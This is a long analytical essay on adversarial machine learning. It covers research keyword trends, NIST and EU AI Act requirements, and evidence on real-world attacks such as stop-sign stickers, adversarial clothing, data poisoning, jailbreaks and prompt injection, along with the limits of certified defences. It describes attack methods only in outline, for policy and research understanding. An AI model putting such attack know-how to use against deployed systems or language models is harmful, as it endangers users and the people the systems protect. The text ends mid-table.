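Researchers also seldom used robustness and safety together. The most common pair of keywords was reliability and robustness, in 4,500 papers, and the fifth most common appeared in 2,223. Robustness and safety was not among the top five pairs, so at most 2,223 of the 322,209 papers, or 0.7 percent, used both. Any pair was uncommon, because 88 percent of the papers used only one keyword. Still, the low overlap gives no reason to treat a rise in "robustness" as a rise in attention to safety. Of the 18 clusters, the one with safety as its leading keyword concerned the testing and verification of neural networks.

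The rise most likely came mainly from changing vocabulary and partly from additional defence papers. The evidence is indirect, and it doesn't rule out a real increase in concern. Researchers may well have adopted the word "robustness" because they had started to care more about how their models would behave in use.

### Data since 2021

The keyword series hasn't been extended. In 2024, Toney-Wails and colleagues used the same 322,209 papers. *Who cares about trust?* is a follow-up by ETO, the observatory that CSET runs. It counts 29,858 articles in the 18 clusters over five years and finds that nearly all the clusters were growing fast, but it gives no new keyword shares. ETO later added a page on adversarial machine learning with data to 2024, described in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. That page covers countries, institutions and citations, not wording.

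The observatory also has a classifier for AI safety research, but it can't show whether research on adversarial examples has become more concerned with safety. The classifier learned to reproduce labels that CSET staff assigned using ETO's written definition, which counts research on adversarial examples as a type of AI safety research.

A new keyword count would also be hard to compare with the old one. Many papers now attack language models, where "safety" often means refusing harmful requests, so that keyword has probably become more common simply because the targets changed. AI writing tools may have affected the wording too. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that abstracts on AI safety had become more similar to those on AI ethics, and they suggest that these tools may be partly responsible.

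### Reading the abstracts

People could settle much of this by reading a sample of the abstracts. They could take 200 papers from cluster 2381 for each year from 2017 to 2021, or all of a year's papers if there were fewer than 200. The total would be at most 1,000, which is manageable, since one of the two researchers behind *Bridging the Gap* labelled 3,550 papers by the risks and remedies they discussed. A sample of 200 would estimate each year's share to within about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to study a 32-point rise.

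The readers would answer the same questions about every paper:

- Is its main contribution an attack, a defence, a test of existing methods or something else?
- Which keywords does it use, and does each one name the field, report a result or describe the problem that the paper tries to solve?
- Does the abstract identify a real use of AI and a harm that an attack could cause?
- Does it treat robustness as valuable in itself? *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) asked a similar question about the impact statements in papers from the NeurIPS 2020 conference.

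The third question matters most, and it also needs answering for papers that use none of the 13 keywords. An abstract about making a self-driving car misread a stop sign can express concern about safety without them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took useful precautions. Their reader saw only titles and abstracts, worked through the papers in random order and chose from a list of categories shuffled each time. A study of change over time should also hide the year, since a reader who expects concern to grow may find more of it in recent papers. It would need at least two readers, so that others could see how often the readers agreed.

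With these labels, a simple calculation could separate a change in the mix of papers from a change in wording. Let d be the share of papers that are defences, and let k_D and k_A be the shares of defence papers and other papers that use a keyword. The overall share is d·k_D + (1 − d)·k_A, and its change over time is

Δd · (k̄_D − k̄_A) + d̄ · Δk_D + (1 − d̄) · Δk_A,

where Δ means the change between the two years and a bar means their average. The first term is the effect of having more defence papers, and the other two are the effect of researchers using keywords more often.

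In another invented example, defences grow from 40 to 55 percent of papers. Keyword use rises from 40 to 75 percent among defences and from 15 to 35 percent among other papers. Overall keyword use then rises from 25 to 57 percent, as in cluster 2381. The larger share of defences accounts for 4.9 points of the rise, and greater keyword use within the two groups for the other 27.1.

Those 27.1 points still need to be explained. If researchers had mainly renamed their field, more abstracts would contain "robustness", but the share that describe a real use and a possible harm would stay about the same. If concern had grown, that share would rise too, including among papers with no keyword. The share would still measure only what researchers write, and many mention self-driving cars in their opening sentence out of habit, then test their method on CIFAR-10.

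## What do trustworthy-AI rules and standards ask for?

Governments and standards bodies have written definitions of trustworthy AI, and several of their texts mention adversarial examples. Most treat them as a security problem, separate from robustness and safety. None of the rules now in force requires a model to reach a set score.

### Robustness, safety and security in NIST's framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. CSET took most of its keywords from the framework. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. Robustness comes under "valid and reliable".

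The table shows how the framework separates the three characteristics closest to this field. The examples are illustrations, not NIST's own.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable (includes robustness) | The system does its job, and keeps doing it in a variety of circumstances | A car's camera system misreads stop signs in fog |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The car drives into a junction and hits someone |
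| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them | Someone alters a stop sign so that the system misreads it |

NIST lists adversarial examples under security, alongside data poisoning and model theft. By this division, most papers on "adversarial robustness" are about security. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because NIST's definition of robustness extends to unanticipated uses, and NIST notes that resilience is related to robustness and covers adversarial use. A single attack on a car could involve all three characteristics.

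The advice on safety is quite different from this field's work. It recommends simulation, testing in the setting where the system will operate, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut the system down or let a person intervene.

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. An organisation could use robust accuracy as a metric, but the framework gives it no way to decide whether 50 percent is good enough. NIST is now revising the framework.

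### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST also publishes a detailed guide to attacks and defences. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems such as image classifiers, they distinguish three goals:

- **Availability:** the attacker stops other people from using the system, for example with inputs that make it consume far more time and energy.
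- **Integrity:** the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs. Adversarial examples belong here, as do backdoors.
- **Privacy:** the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model.

Attacks on generative systems, which produce text or images, can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around a developer's restrictions. For these systems, prompt injection appears under all four goals instead of evasion being a separate category.

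Vassilev and colleagues name three defences against adversarial examples that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network gives the same label to every input in some region, but it is slow, scales badly and supports only some of the operations networks use.

Designers can prove some cryptographic systems secure under stated conditions. The guide acknowledges that the machine-learning algorithms in common use have no comparable proofs, so developers adopt many defences simply because they seem to work. Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so detection is not an easier defence. Another theoretical result shows that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that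 makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

Vassilev and colleagues also complain that published results routinely can't be compared because reliable benchmarks are lacking. This criticism is fair for language models but too harsh for CIFAR-10, which has RobustBench.

They recommend measuring a defence's effects on accuracy, robustness and fairness together, because improving one often worsens another. One defence is clearly better than another only if it does better on at least one measure and no worse on the others, and few defences meet that condition. Adversarial training, for example, made Mądry and colleagues' network far more robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about eight percentage points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the network is for. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation about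 how much risk is acceptable, because that also depends on the use.

They cite the framework for the concept of "robustness" but describe it much more narrowly, as the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy. Since the meaning varies even between two documents from one agency, a keyword search can't show which meaning a researcher had in mind.

They suggest that robustness to attacks may be important for safety, but that it is neither a complete solution to safety nor merely a part of it. They leave the exact relationship to future work.

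### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike NIST's documents, the European Union's AI Act is law. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, include safety components in transport, robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and remote biometric identification. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must give it an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

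The article covers robustness and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4, on robustness, addresses errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, lists adversarial examples along with data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

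This is close to NIST's division. What researchers call natural robustness is robustness in the Act, and what they call adversarial robustness is cybersecurity.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. The instructions could include a figure for robust accuracy, but the Act doesn't require any specific measure of robustness.

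No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them that year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
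- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. That criticism seems fair for Article 15, because a later date doesn't define an "appropriate level" of robustness.

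### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

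This duty has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The Act's only current requirement for adversarial testing therefore applies to language models and similar systems. The article that names adversarial examples will not take effect for another year.

"Adversarial testing" here is broader than running PGD. Systemic risks are large-scale harms to areas such as public health and security, so a suitable test might have experts try to make a model help with a biological weapon. Of the rules in these texts, this is the clearest example of using attacks to investigate safety.

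The Act doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how skilled the testers should be or what success rate is acceptable. Robust accuracy would be of little use as a measure, because these models don't choose from a fixed list of labels and there is no agreed perturbation budget. Alternatives include the success rate after a given number of attempts and the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, but neither has an obvious pass mark. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so all of those systems would have failed a rule that allowed no universal jailbreaks.

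A technical standard is unlikely to fill the gap soon either. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

### Europe's unfinished standards

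Harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They are the most likely place for a phrase like "appropriate level" to be defined precisely. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, the request listed adversarial examples among the threats to cover.

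CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in its public enquiry. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work but not how well its model resists attack.

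The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph is further along than the one for robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft known as prEN 18282. The public could comment on it until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It doesn't give a norm or a value of ε to specify how small the perturbation must be.

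The draft's chapter on testing will look familiar to researchers because its sections on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge together make up much of a threat model. The draft's stated aim is to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, and the chapter includes a section on acceptance criteria. But that section begins on the same page as the next chapter, so it is probably too short to contain a separate pass mark for each kind of high-risk system.

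The draft also lets providers use another technique if one isn't reasonably attainable and justify the choice in their documentation. It doesn't guarantee protection against every possible attack, which is realistic given the history of broken defences.

Work on the robustness standard has restarted. The committee first planned a single document on accuracy and robustness, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as a project begun in May 2025. DIN now lists robustness as a separate part, begun on 4 August 2026. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a non-binding guide to robustness that refers readers to the earlier combined draft.

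The timetable for a robustness standard is tight. The quality management standard went to public enquiry in late 2025 and took up to about a year to come out, even under the faster procedure. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to reach public enquiry by around the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027.

### ISO/IEC 24029 and ETSI's security standard

International standards on the robustness of neural networks already exist. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, publish them as the ISO/IEC 24029 series:

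- **Part 1** gives background on existing ways to assess robustness, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).
- **Part 2** covers formal methods. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes it as a guide to selecting, applying and managing them to prove robustness properties.
- **Part 3**, still a draft when ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* described it, covers statistical methods, which explore a network's behaviour over a wide range of inputs.

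Part 2 corresponds fairly well to academic work that proves a network is robust around a particular image, and Part 3 to work that estimates how often a network fails on a sample of inputs. Such estimates need care when attackers are a concern, because random testing can easily miss a rare fault.

The series explains how to assess a network, but its stated scope does not include setting a required result. A company could follow Part 2 exactly even if it proved its network robust on only a tenth of its test images. The series is also not among the harmonised standards published so far, so following it brings no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

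*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), from ETSI, the third of Europe's standards bodies, covers AI security in general. Its 2025 draft was only 16 pages, which leaves little room for detailed tests of adversarial examples. The standard isn't meant for academics who build and test systems purely for research, so it wouldn't apply to most of the networks in this field's experiments.

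### Could robust accuracy show compliance?

A robust accuracy figure could serve as evidence under several of these texts, but it wouldn't be enough on its own under any of them.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Numerical pass mark | What robust accuracy could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary, under revision | None | One of the metrics an organisation chooses |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | None | A way to compare defences, alongside accuracy and fairness |
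| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | Evidence for measures that prevent attacks |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | None | Very little |
| Draft prEN 18282 | Unfinished | Unlikely | A result from adversarial testing |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published | None in its stated scope | A result to report, especially if proved |
| ETSI standard | Published | None for robust accuracy | Supporting evidence at most |

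Robust accuracy describes a model, whereas Article 15 applies to a whole system. Suppose an operator installs a detector that recognises HopSkipJump's repeated queries and blocks the account. The detector helps meet Article 15's requirement that providers detect and respond to attacks, but it does not change the model's white-box robust accuracy, because that test gives the attacker the weights. Adversarial training can raise robust accuracy a great deal, but it helps only with prevention.

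A pass mark would also be meaningless without a fixed budget. Almost any network does well if ε is small enough, so a provider could pass by choosing a small budget. Even with ε fixed at 8/255, a sensible pass mark would be hard to set. A requirement of 90 percent would exclude the best CIFAR-10 model described above, which reaches 71.1 percent, while a requirement of 70 percent would accept that model despite its many errors under attack. CIFAR-10 also contains only small images of animals and vehicles, so results on it are weak evidence about a system that marks exams.

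A standard would be more practical if it specified the test procedure without setting a required score. It could require providers to publish their threat model, run a minimum set of attacks such as AutoAttack, add an adaptive attack designed for their own defence, and report the results alongside ordinary accuracy. Researchers already expect this of each other, although many published defences have not met that expectation. A proof of robustness would be stronger evidence than the results of any of these attacks, if the provider could obtain one for a realistic perturbation budget.

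### Two American funding programmes

US research funders also separated safety from security. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, launched in 2023, excluded work on securing them against adversaries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had paid for that work through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019. A proposal to improve adversarial training would have suited GARD but not the Foundation's programme.

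The Foundation may have excluded attackers partly for administrative reasons, since it already had another programme for cybersecurity. Two programmes are also too few to show how American research money was divided overall. But they are a clear example of funders using the field's vocabulary in the same way as its researchers. The funders put "robustness" in the name of GARD, which was entirely about attackers, and "safe" in the name of the programme that excluded them.

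## Do the attacks researchers study resemble real ones?

Most of the research described so far treats an adversarial example as an ordinary input with a small change, and the draft European standard does the same. A spammer or a thief has no reason to keep the change small if a larger one works. Known attackers mostly use much simpler methods than PGD, although the records are too sparse to rule out sophisticated attacks. Physical attacks often succeed in the laboratory but have been far less reliable against commercial cars.

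### Few attackers need an invisible change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody would notice, and found no convincing example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may alter it only within a small limit.

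The attackers they considered realistic have looser limits:

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping or a wide border.
- Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards accept as a real face.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

They also went through the examples that papers on defences use as motivation, and found an easier route for most of them.

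| Attack in the research literature | Easier route |
|---|---|
| Mark a stop sign subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it | Knock the sign over or put a bag over it |
| Wear specially patterned glasses to impersonate someone at a checkpoint | Wear a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard |
| Alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it | Use a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs |
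| Alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount | Forge a cheque in the ordinary way |

Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A self-driving car therefore has to cope with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks it.

A defence against small changes can help an attacker who submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. Adversarial training, for example, more than doubled the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on such images.

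Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, which had withstood many attacks that limited how much each pixel could change. When they altered the background without limit but left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0 percent. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and found an error after a median of 6 queries.

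### The case for a controlled test

Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method and the 2018 critique, intended small changes to images as a toy problem that would be easy to score, not as a prediction of real attacks. Because such changes leave the correct label the same, a program can score thousands of altered images without a person checking them. In the 2018 paper, Goodfellow adds that work on small changes is useful basic research if it reveals how networks fail, and that it may help security later.

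Testing a network on small changes can also show that it lacks a broader kind of robustness. A small change preserves what a picture shows, so a network that fails on one doesn't resist every content-preserving change. A network that passes may still fail on larger changes that preserve the content.

Gilmer and colleagues accept the scientific motive but object to papers that claim to improve security. They point out that solutions to the toy problem have not carried over to other kinds of attack. The digit network is a good example. So robust accuracy is a reasonable way to study networks but a poor measure of how safe a product is from criminals.

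Goodfellow's co-authors argue that a defence that causes more ordinary errors should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow disagrees on this point. He argues that attackers care about how easily they can find and repeat an error, so the right choice of model depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison in the paper, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

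### Phishing, spam and the cost of an attack

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared the research with what security companies deal with. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied three cases from industry.

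In the first, a cybersecurity company shared data from a deep-learning detector that its customers used to spot phishing websites. During July 2022 the detector could not classify about 9,000 pages with confidence, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest, and the paper's website provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which used tricks that had been known for decades.

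This sample contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary, so it would miss the most successful adversarial pages. Those would make the detector confident that they were harmless, and no expert would look at them. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits produced confident errors of this kind. The case is good evidence that old tricks still cause problems for a modern detector, but it can't rule out gradient-based attacks.

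The second case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks made in bulk, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system's response is also delayed and depends on several layers, which seriously hinders an attack like HopSkipJump that needs the answer to one query before choosing the next.

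The third was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Query counts don't measure this human effort or the consequences of being flagged.

Research papers seldom consider such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues checked 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 concerned adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the attacker's own work. The team makes four recommendations:

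- Define the attacker's goals and abilities against the whole system, which is usually much more than one model.
- Include human effort in the cost of attacks and defences.
- Have companies cooperate more with academics, for example by paying for reported flaws and releasing outlines of their systems.
- Publish source code, which only half of the papers had done, and treat mistakes in it as something to learn from.

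They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common, whereas the field usually assumes that the attacker knows everything. Such defences make sense mainly for companies that can update them every week.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports, and the authors concede in their slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)". The use of gradients also doesn't reliably distinguish research attacks from real ones, since Square Attack and the Boundary Attack, both from research, don't use any. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one, which any patient criminal could do. But *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks work less well against commercial cloud services than research papers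 suggest, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the experiments.

### What companies know about the attacks

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.) Only five had a working knowledge of the subject, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

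When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, asked why so few companies had defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing website without any mention of security. Nearly half had never heard of such attacks, and all but one had no defence in place. The interviews revealed three main barriers:

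- Employers, clients and courses rarely required anyone to learn about the attacks, and most of the material was in research papers that participants found hard to use.
- Almost nobody tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and nobody monitored one for attacks afterwards.
- Responsibility was unclear between security teams and machine-learning teams, and there were few ready-made tools.

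Neither sample is representative, and both studies are old. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another study, with 72 participants, that also found low awareness. The lack of defences is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, because people who have never heard of an attack can't have assessed its risk. Companies that know about adversarial examples might still reasonably decide that they are a small risk compared with stolen passwords.

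### What the incident records contain

For the CSET report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) checked two public collections of AI incidents in September 2022. The collection kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, listed 15 attacks on AI systems. Only one was a real attack of a kind that researchers study, the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The AI Incident Database had four incidents marked as deliberate, and only one was such an attack, the poisoning of an image-search algorithm. Neither collection had a clear case of a real attacker using the kind of adversarial example described in this field's papers.

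Mink and colleagues name two more real attacks. In one, attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it flagged harmless files. In the other, attackers got past the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, and impersonated its customers. The second attack is certainly evasion, but attackers can evade a model without using gradients.

Sorting the known cases by method gives a clearer picture than counting them together.

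| Method | Documented use by real attackers |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based adversarial examples | None in the 2022 searches |
| Simple evasion | Phishing pages, spam hidden in images, re-filmed video streams |
| Evasion by an unspecified method | Ant Group's face recognition |
| Data poisoning | Tay, the image-search algorithm, VirusTotal |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts that users shared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 |
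| Prompt injection | Not covered, since the searches predate ChatGPT |

Prompt injection belongs in a separate row because it requires neither a small change to the input nor a gradient. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition wrote thousands of successful prompt injections, but they did so as part of a test. If criminals now use prompt injection widely, attacks on language models are a practical problem, but that isn't evidence that criminals have started using PGD.

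The searches are four years old, but later papers still rely on them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues when it says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients. It adds that an intruder can't see the detector's weights, that outsiders normally can't query it, and that the features of network traffic are too closely linked for an intruder to change them freely.

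Many real attacks probably go unrecorded. Musser and colleagues think that MITRE's list severely undercounts them, because companies don't want the publicity. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed were monitoring for attacks, so most of their companies wouldn't have known about one. The one participant who worked in defence intelligence said of such attacks, "we see it all the time". That is a single unverified remark, but it comes from a field where attackers have money and expertise. There is strong evidence that simple methods are common and often sufficient, but much less evidence about how often capable attackers use better ones.

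### Road signs and commercial cars

A physical attack has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

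The team took the three published attacks that had hidden physical signs from models other than the ones used to build the attacks. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them using two public surrogate models. They then drove four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 towards stop signs and 25 mph signs covered with the resulting stickers. Only one car recognised both kinds of sign, so there were five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogate models, that made 30 combinations.

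In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack failed all three times. The other two, both stop signs tested on the same car, worked every time. The success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer in the original papers. Success meant that the car didn't display the sign to its driver, so the test doesn't show that any car would have driven through a junction. The team drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and results could differ on a real road.

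The cars' memory may explain some of the failures. In three of the four, a sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the place where it stood. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack works 90 percent of the time at each, independently. It hides the sign throughout with a probability of only

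0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Making a false sign appear is easier, because one success is enough. Even an attack with a 10 percent chance of working at each moment has a 65 percent chance overall. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks that had worked roughly 50 to 90 percent of the time worked 6.6 percent of the time or less, even when the attacker had the model's weights.

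Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car that was fooled had it, and the one car without it resisted every attack.

### Clothes that hide a person

Printed patterns can also hide a person from an object detector. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tested posters and clothes against detectors including the widely used YOLOv2. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates of up to 100 percent for a person standing still and 77 percent for one moving.

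Adversarial patches on clothing typically weaken when the clothes fold or the wearer keeps moving, and they often look conspicuous, according to *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025). Researchers have therefore started to cover whole garments. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) repeats a pattern across a piece of cloth, simulates how the cloth would stretch, and tailors it into clothes that defeated several defended detectors. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds its camouflage from small repeatable tiles to address the same problems.

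The clothes are a clear example of an attack that doesn't follow the small-change rule. They need to look like clothes, but nobody compares them with an unaltered original. They would be useful to someone avoiding an automatic camera, though a simpler object such as an umbrella might also work.

### From a fooled model to a crash

A self-driving car combines its vision model with other components, which may correct the model's mistakes. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three complete driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker knew the vision model's weights but nothing about the rest of the system, and could place one printed patch in the scene.

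Patches designed to stop the car often worked on different systems, but steering it off course was harder. In two of the systems, the model predicts points along the road and a separate controller turns them into steering. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target, the system ignores them and steers towards the target, so an attack could fool the model without turning the car.

Other tests have also had mixed results. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites one in which a vision model missed its target more than 70 percent of the time with no effect on the car's driving. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road made a lane-keeping system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

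Newer driving models are not obviously safer. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches in simulation using recorded driving data, and the rate at which a planner called DiffusionDrive came dangerously close in time to a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. Physical tests of whole driving systems can be very small. *Beyond Crash* (2026) attacked a model car on indoor tracks as it followed another model car that displayed patches on a phone.

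### What a certificate is worth

Certified defences such as randomized smoothing prove that no change below a certain size can alter a label, so they should avoid most arguments about which attacks to test. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that these defences may give users a false sense of security.

Cullen and colleagues' main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, not whether the current label is right. If a classifier gave every image the same label, with 75 percent of the votes on noisy copies of it, every image would get a certificate and most of the labels would be wrong. An adversarial example can also get a certificate if it lies far enough inside the wrong class. Certificates also help attackers by showing how far away the nearest error must be, so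 Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see them.

The choice of norm also matters. An L2 certificate of radius R guarantees protection against L∞ changes only up to R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph and a radius of 0.5, that is 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Rotating or shifting the picture usually changes it by more than the certificate covers.

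Certificates also depend on the software that issues them. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three flaws in an existing certifier. One flaw would let someone who chose a model's initial weights obtain certificates for inputs on which the model was not robust.

The best reply comes from an earlier paper, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). It argues that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that certificates can end the cycle of broken defences. This is a strong argument given how often defences have been broken, because no future attack can break a correct proof within its stated limits. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they worry that people will hear "guarantee" and neglect other precautions.

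A certificate can also be used to rule out small alterations as the cause of an error. Suppose a system receives an image with a certified L2 radius of 0.5. If an attacker altered the original by less than 0.5, the original lies inside the certified region and has the same label, so the attack didn't change the label. The label may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error. This reasoning fails once the alteration exceeds the radius. A sticker on a stop sign easily exceeds it, since turning even one black pixel white moves an image by an L2 distance of about 1.7.

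## Does progress on adversarial robustness amount to progress on safety?

Progress on robustness usually means that a model makes fewer errors under a standard attack. To count as progress on safety, it should also reduce the harm that AI systems cause. Researchers who want safer AI might use tests that mostly measure general ability, or good tests of attacks that cause little harm. Their aims, the quality of their tests and the effect of their work on harm therefore need separate evidence.

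### What researchers say they want

The rise in trustworthy-AI keywords is weak evidence of researchers' aims. More direct evidence comes from 2020, when NeurIPS required papers to include a statement about their wider impact. For *Adversarial for Good?*, a study of these statements, four researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust" and "attack", then picked out 91 papers about attacking or defending machine-learning models. At least two of them read each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 91 papers, 88 had a statement.

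| What the impact statement does | Statements (out of 88) |
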